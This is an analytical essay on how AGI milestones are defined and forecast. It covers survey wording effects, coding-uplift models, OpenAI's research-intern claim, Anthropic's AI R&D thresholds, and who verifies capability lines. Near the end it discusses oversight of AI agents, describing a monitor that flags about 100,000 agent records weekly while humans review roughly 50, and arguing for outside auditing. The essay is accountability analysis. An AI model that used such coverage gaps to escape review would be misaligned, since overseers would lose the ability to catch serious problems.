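The medians below are the dates by which forecasters collectively gave each event a 50% chance of happening. The first row comes from *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020) as it stood in October 2025. The other rows come from Metaculus question lists.

| When people forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
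|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The gap in each row comes mainly from the difference in criteria. The strong question's model car task probably accounts for much of it, since the weak question requires no robot. The changes from one row to the next come mainly from changes in forecasters' beliefs, because the criteria for each question stayed the same. Between June and October 2026, the strong question's median moved to a date more than two years earlier.

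The gap between the two forecast dates also depends on how fast people expect progress to be. The stricter definition requires a system to do more, and forecasters have to estimate how many years that will take. If they expect faster progress, the dates move closer together even though the definitions haven't changed.

Between October 2025 and June 2026, the weak median moved eight months further into the future, even though AI models were improving quickly. Forecasters presumably became less sure that anybody would run the tests or that the judges would accept the results. The Loebner contest no longer takes place, and a company has little reason to test its best model on a 1984 Atari game. The October 2026 forecast supports this explanation, because Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the date would be 23 September 2026 or earlier, which was already in the past. Some forecasters apparently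 thought a qualifying system existed and hadn't been recognised, though others may have left old predictions in place.

Manifold's play-money market *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* uses the same criteria as the strong Metaculus question but has shown an expected date of 2036. Part of the difference arises because an expected date is an average, which a few very late guesses can push well past the median. A much smaller Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gives a 76% chance that the strong criteria are too easy. Its creator will judge whether the system that meets the criteria feels like AGI, so traders have to predict the creator's opinion as well as the technology.

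### Every task or every occupation

The AI Impacts survey shows how much wording can matter even when two milestones are nearly the same. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked one group about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked another about "full automation of labour", which arrives when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. They told both groups to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

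| Milestone | Respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The milestone for occupations should therefore arrive at about the same time as the one for tasks, or earlier, but the forecast in the survey was 69 years later. The survey assigned respondents to questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar beliefs about AI, and nearly all of the gap must come from the questions.

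Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the question about full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem further away.
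- People may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks.
- They may have imagined companies actually replacing their workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

The last explanation is plausible because even specialists have misread the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes full automation as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. A new survey could test these explanations by changing one feature at a time, for example by giving both groups the same list of occupations first.

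The survey's forecasts also depended heavily on the form of the question. Half the respondents gave the year by which they expected a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of success. The other half gave the chance of success by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For machines that can do every task, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second, although both groups had the same definition and presumably similar beliefs.

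The survey's dates also depend on how researchers analyse the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. The choice of curve probably matters most for 2116, 93 years after the survey, because some respondents were asked only about dates up to 50 years ahead.

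The gap between forecasts for tasks and occupations goes back to at least 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a survey from that year in which respondents expected full automation of occupations in 122 years, about 77 years after machines that could do every task. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of reaching each milestone moved from 2060 to 2047 for tasks and from 2164 to 2116 for occupations. These shifts are better evidence of changing beliefs than the gap is, because the definitions stayed the same.

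Some of those beliefs were still too cautious. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. GPT-6 Astra's Erdős proofs suggest it needed about three. If the respondents made a similar mistake about other tasks, their forecast of 2047 would be too late, however carefully the survey defined its milestone.

Even when two surveys both use the abbreviation HLMI, they may define it differently. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it meant machines that could do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker paid to do them. The AI Impacts definition requires machines to do every task. The remaining tasks could include the hardest work, so a difference between the two surveys' forecast dates doesn't show that opinion has changed.

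### A panel's vote and an automated coder

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a longer definition of AGI. The AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 2047.

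The "if so" makes the date look earlier than it is, because the forecast assumes that AGI arrives this century. If there is an 80% chance of that, and a 50% chance of arrival by 2050 given that assumption, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecasts were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between them reaches 62.5% in about 2057 or 2058. This date is approximate, because the medians of many people's answers don't combine exactly as one person's probabilities do.

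The institute's experts put AGI later than the AI Impacts date of 2047, especially without the condition. This is odd, because the institute's AGI doesn't have to do physical work and its panel answered in spring 2026, after more than two years of rapid progress. Both facts should make the date earlier. The definition can't explain the difference, since the institute's milestone is the less demanding one. Perhaps the experts expect slower progress than the AI Impacts respondents did, and perhaps they also expect a delay before half of the panel agrees. The figures can't separate these explanations.

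Asking forecasters to predict a panel's vote can also confuse readers. A forecaster may be sure that AGI will exist in 2045 and still doubt that most colleagues will admit it. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its introduction to the panel, after critics complained that it reported forecasts of votes as ordinary probabilities. The institute's 2026 article also isn't entirely consistent about the threshold for AGI. A footnote describes AGI as beating "top human performance" on most non-physical tasks, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile.

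The same panel also forecast when AI would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a person at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, superforecasters said 2028 and members of the public said 2037. The experts' date for this milestone was about 20 years earlier than their conditional date for AGI, a larger gap than the nine years at most between groups. The 20-year gap also reflects a belief about progress, that it will take a long time to get from software tasks to every office job.

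The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects its own milestone, the "automated coder", much sooner. The milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's director moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a colleague moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both used the same definition, so the remaining gap of about two years comes entirely from their different beliefs about when the milestone will be reached.

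The director gave several reasons for his change. He now thought that METR's time horizon was doubling every four months rather than every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, so he now thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one year, down from three. He kept the same definition of the milestone but changed his view of how METR scores relate to it.

A simplified calculation shows how much each change matters. The longest 80% horizon in April 2026 was about 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching a three-year horizon from there takes about 12 doublings.

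| Required horizon | Doubling time | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 66 months |
| 3 years | 4 months | 48 months |
| 1 year | 4 months | 42 months |

Faster doubling moves the forecast 18 months earlier, and the lower requirement moves it another six. If the lower requirement is applied first, it moves the forecast by about nine months. The new requirement therefore accounts for between a quarter and just over a third of the 24-month change. The project's own model is more complicated and gives earlier dates, partly because it allows for growth to speed up.

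Dividing the requirement by three has a modest effect because exponential growth makes up a factor of three quickly. But this is reassuring only if some horizon does correspond to an automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which the project published in August, says it's unclear whether any finite horizon would.

The August update therefore prefers coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In the simplest version of the model, uplift minus one grows exponentially. The director put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus one at five months, and the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If an automated coder needed an uplift of 32, the wait would be 25 months. If current uplift were only 1.2, the top of the range METR found in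 a study it considered biased downwards, the wait would be 33 months. So in this model, uncertainty about current uplift affects the forecast more than a large change in the uplift needed for an automated coder.

The forecasts for an automated coder in 2028 and the institute's AGI in 2050 are 22 years apart. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since the first milestone covers one kind of work and the second covers every non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project also forecasts an AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is at least as demanding as the institute's AGI. One of its forecasters thinks it quite unlikely that this would take more than five years after the automated coder, once AI is also speeding up work on hardware. On that view, the difference in definitions accounts for at most about five of the 22 years. Much of the rest is a disagreement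 about whether automated coding would quickly lead to AI that can do the other kinds of work. The project's August forecasts also assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, while the institute's panel had to allow for delays.

### Altman's predictions for 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. That June he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would probably bring systems that can figure out novel insights. Both predictions have a date, but neither has a source for judging the outcome or a rule for doubtful cases. The first is also hard to refute, because Altman wrote only that it "may" happen.

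On the weak reading, an agent is any system that can take actions. OpenAI launched Operator later that January, so the prediction came true within weeks. There is some evidence for the part about companies. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026. Customers don't usually pay that much for a tool that doesn't affect their work, though revenue doesn't measure how much their output changed.

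The prediction was wrong on the strict reading, which requires an agent to do several days of work for a user. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best agents of 2025, would probably have failed most three-day tasks. The first system with decent evidence of completing more than half of them is Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Altman's prediction was therefore about eight months too early if a 50% success rate is enough, but if an agent has to succeed 80% of the time, the event he predicted for 2025 probably hasn't happened yet.

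The prediction about novel insights did better. If AI only has to aid in invention, the prediction isn't very informative, because scientists were already using chatbots to develop ideas before 2026 began. Altman's own wording sets a higher standard, since a system that "figures out" an insight has to come up with it. OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture in May 2026 meets that standard, so he was right, at least in mathematics.

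The exact claim matters even here. Another forecaster predicted in January 2026 that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After the summer's results she decided that she had been wrong, but Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes the case as more ambiguous than she had assumed. AI could prove a theorem good enough for such a journal in 2026, but the journal might not accept the paper until a year or more later.

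On the strict reading, an innovator must work like a scientist and also find the problem itself, and there was no good public evidence of such a system by early December 2026. But Altman predicted only novel insights for 2026, so it would be unfair to fail him for the lack of a complete artificial scientist. It would also be too generous to count his prediction about agents as correct just because Operator could book a table.

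## Who decides that a line has been crossed, and what follows?

Altman didn't say who would judge his predictions for 2025 and 2026. In October 2025 he set a more definite goal, an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026, and on 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had succeeded. OpenAI had chosen the goal, defined it and measured the results itself. No payment or safety rule seems to have depended on whether the goal was met, so the company risked little beyond some credibility if its announcement was mistaken.

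Other capability lines have larger consequences, so it matters much more who decides whether they have been crossed. For years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft tied valuable rights to the arrival of AGI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have promised stricter precautions for models that reach certain levels of danger.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The goal had sounded harder six months earlier. In *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, Velikov summarises a March article in MIT Technology Review that describes an autonomous intern able to do such tasks independently. "Independently" may not be OpenAI's own word, but a system that needs direction is easier to build.

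The September definition doesn't set a required success rate. On a literal reading, a system that finished one three-day task would qualify, however many others it failed. OpenAI did measure how often its agents succeed, but it highlights the result for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In the previous six months, more than half of the successful runs on those tasks needed at least one human intervention, which is consistent with working under direction but not with working independently. OpenAI later reported that its agents completed 35% of such tasks alone in October. If success keeps falling with task length at the rate its figures suggest, the agents would complete about 17% of three-day tasks alone.

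OpenAI used an AI classifier to determine which runs had succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Suppose 60 of 100 runs succeed, 20 fail and the other 20 are uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain runs gives a success rate of 75%, although the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day its research staff worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure counts running time, so a day an agent spends on a bad idea counts as much as a day that leads to a discovery.

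Some of the less formal evidence is more persuasive. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical help, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. People don't usually stop asking colleagues for help unless they can get it elsewhere. But this evidence is about fixing infrastructure, and high-level planning is still a minimal part of what the agents produce. OpenAI's claim to have built an intern is therefore believable if the intern may have plenty of help, as human interns do. OpenAI hasn't shown that its intern can usually work alone for three days.

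OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Unless OpenAI specifies beforehand how much less, it will again be deciding what counts as success after seeing the results.

A premature claim of this kind can mislead customers and investors, while a late one would leave the public without warning of automated research that could speed up AI development. OpenAI thinks companies should have to report their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help. Regular measurements made in the same way would show this progress better than an announcement, because nobody would have to decide in which month a system reached the level of an intern.

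### How much research Claude leads

Eleven days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development AI performs. Raj explains the scale in *AI is now building AI*. It comes from Epoch AI and runs from level 0, where AI has no part in a task, to level 5, where it works with no human involved. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

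Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. "Leads" overstates Claude's role at level 4, since a person still gives the instruction and supervises the work.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that no standard method exists. Even a small bias could noticeably change the result. If 90% of the work is at levels 3 and 4, and the rater's only error is to mistake one in ten level-3 tasks for level 4, the true share that Claude leads is about 19% rather than 26%.

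The February result makes a constant bias of that size less likely. If more than a tenth of the work had been at level 3 in February, the same error would have pushed the reported share above 1%. So if Anthropic used the same rater throughout, the rise is better established than the exact figure. Human researchers could check the model's ratings by rating a random sample of the tasks without seeing how the model rated them.

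Even a correct figure wouldn't measure how much faster research is going. Suppose that the 26% is a share of working time, and that AI makes this work instantaneous while the rest takes as long as before. The research would then take 74% of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times (1/0.74). To double the overall speed, the other 74% would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast. As AI takes over more tasks, the ones it can't do increasingly determine the pace.

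Staff estimates are much larger: in informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company proportionally faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already challenged an earlier figure of four times. Its author guessed, with low confidence, that the figure was about 1.55 times.

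### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In 2019 OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Originally, OpenAI's board would decide whether it had. TechRadar describes the clause as rather vague and says that only OpenAI could invoke it. OpenAI also had a reason to invoke it early.

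In 2023 the two companies reportedly agreed that OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, according to documents that The Information described and Willison cites. Profits are easier to check than intelligence, but they're a strange measure of it. A narrow system that was extremely good at placing advertisements might earn $100 billion, while one that surpassed every mathematician might not. The clause referred to the ability to generate the profits, so the companies could still have disagreed about how much a system was likely to earn.

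Under a new agreement in October 2025, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Once the panel verified a declaration, OpenAI would no longer owe Microsoft a share of its revenue. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though these rights would end in 2030 in any case. It would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, whether or not AGI had been verified. Microsoft's announcement didn't name the panel's members or describe a test.

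The panel could have rejected a premature declaration, which was presumably Microsoft's greater worry, but the announcement gave the panel no role if OpenAI built AGI and said nothing. Wrongly verifying AGI would largely have moved money from Microsoft to OpenAI, and wrongly rejecting it would have done the reverse. The panel would therefore have had no obvious reason to fear one mistake more than the other, and could have asked whether OpenAI had more likely than not built AGI.

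In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached hadn't changed. Two months later they removed most of the terms that depended on them. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies, which is consistent with Brockman's remark at Astra's launch that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. The companies had replaced a capability threshold with dates and a maximum payment, which are much harder to dispute.

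### Acting before anyone has proved the danger

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy on dangerous capabilities. Its highest level for cybersecurity, Critical, is roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said publicly that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had only preliminary evidence, but it immediately required researchers to run Astra in more secure environments. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the level. If it had waited for that conclusion, Astra would have run under weaker restrictions for more than three weeks.

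It can be right to restrict a model on suspicion. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, F the cost of restricting a harmless model, and M the extra harm from failing to restrict a dangerous one. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p > F / (F + M). If a false alarm costs $20 million and a missed danger costs $2 billion, the company should restrict the model once p exceeds about 1%.

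The same formula gives very different results for contracts and achievements. The costs in this table are invented, and only their ratio matters.

| Decision | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict a possibly dangerous model | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| End payments under a contract | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Announce an achievement | 3 | 1 | 75% |

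"Cannot rule out" would be a bad rule for achievements, because weak tests would make them easier to claim. Suppose a system fails all 20 open problems that an evaluator gives it. The 95% Wilson interval for its success rate still reaches up to 16%, so the evaluator can't rule out that it would solve one in ten. That is no reason to call it an innovator. But if the 20 tasks were attempts to break into a hospital's computers, the same result would offer little reassurance, since an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt is independent and has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

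The "cannot rule out" rule also gives developers a good reason to improve their safety tests, because bad tests leave more doubt and so lead to more restrictions. If a company had to restrict only models it had shown to be dangerous, it could avoid restrictions by testing badly.

Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones that could do far more damage. An evaluator can partly test for CB-1 by having volunteers carry out harmless laboratory steps with and without the model. Nobody can safely test whether a model would help people make a worse pathogen than any that exists, so evidence about CB-2 has to be indirect.

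In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, although it said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If the level is meant as a precaution, "not reached" should mean that the evidence makes the capability very unlikely, not just that nobody has demonstrated it.

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to almost any model, because no finite number of tests can reduce the probability that it has crossed the line to zero. A developer therefore needs to state how small that probability must be. False alarms can also keep useful tools from people who defend computers or develop vaccines, and after several of them a company may stop taking its own alarms seriously.

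The restrictions on Astra had a limited effect on OpenAI's total training work. In the following week, the computing OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, but the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. A false alarm would therefore have wasted little computing, though it would still have delayed work on the best model. For the same reason, restricting one model may do very little to slow the company as a whole.

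### Reasons to declare early or late

Announcing impressive capabilities helps a company attract customers, staff and investors, but reaching a safety threshold can require expensive security work or delay a release. A company may therefore be tempted to exaggerate a capability in its advertisements and understate it in its safety reports.

A warning can also be good publicity. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes a long-standing accusation that Anthropic does "doom marketing", promoting its products by stressing how dangerous they are. In June 2026 the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. The timing doesn't show that the warning was insincere, but outsiders can't judge a company's sincerity from its announcements.

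The incentives to declare late could matter for Anthropic's AI research threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version in the company's July 2026 policy. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it sees its AI's overall capabilities improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as they did during the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from extra computing power or other resources. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

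In August Anthropic reported that it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold. In early November, however, it warned in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so a company has a strong reason to mention a risk that it might otherwise describe more cautiously.

The same week, METR published an outside estimate, having spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the current rate of improvement on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the rate has exactly doubled, it would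 have risen to about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI.

Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on how it treats this uncertainty. On the company's own benchmark index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the required doubling. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the line. That seems right if the threshold is meant to trigger precautions, since a doubling can't be ruled out.

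There are reasonable grounds for doubt, though. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR itself warns that progress may have been unusually slow in its comparison period, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, while the policy refers to capabilities overall.

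### What outsiders can check

The usual argument for leaving these decisions to developers is that only they have the models, the data and the staff who understand them. This is partly true. METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had given in an earlier system card because METR could include new models that the company hadn't released. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have concluded that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from a jump when Mythos appeared. METR also relied on two Anthropic researchers, who probably knew the most about the subject, to collect and explain data.

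But this is a reason to give outsiders access, not to let a company judge itself. Outside accountants know a firm's business less well than its managers do, but they can audit its books because the managers have to show them the records. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. No outsider could have discovered that without access.

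METR saw internal test scores, computing data, surveys and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive, and METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. AI companies give METR free use of their models, but it doesn't accept payment for its evaluations. This makes it much more independent than a company's own staff, though it still needed an invitation to carry out the assessment.

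The public can check much less. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that this had happened and which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster and so increase the danger.

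His argument is a good reason to keep the details out of newspapers, but not to keep them from a government that has promised to protect them. Zvi recommends that the US Congress demand the full report. OpenAI itself wrote in June 2026 that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules, safeguards, and accountability mechanisms" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, evidence about automated AI research currently depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. The few laws that require openness about advanced AI don't focus on such research.

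Anthropic has promised a more permanent arrangement. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of research that Claude leads. McCandlish says METR's assessment was separate from this plan, so its findings don't show how well the plan works.

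Anthropic's monitoring of its agents would be a good place for these evaluators to start. An automatic system flags about 100,000 records of the agents' work each week, and human reviewers see about 50 of them. An outside evaluator could check a random sample of 300 unreviewed records for serious problems. Even if the sample contained none, the true rate could be as high as 1.3%, the upper limit of the Wilson interval, which would mean about 1,300 serious cases a week that no person had seen. The evaluators would need to check thousands of records, perhaps with help from a second AI system, before they could say that such cases were rare.

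Six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 that provides for external auditors. No court can enforce it. An auditor could usefully check whether a company had followed its own policy on the day it restricted a model. But whether the policy's threshold was in the right place depends on how much risk other people should bear, and neither an auditor nor the company has any special authority to decide that.
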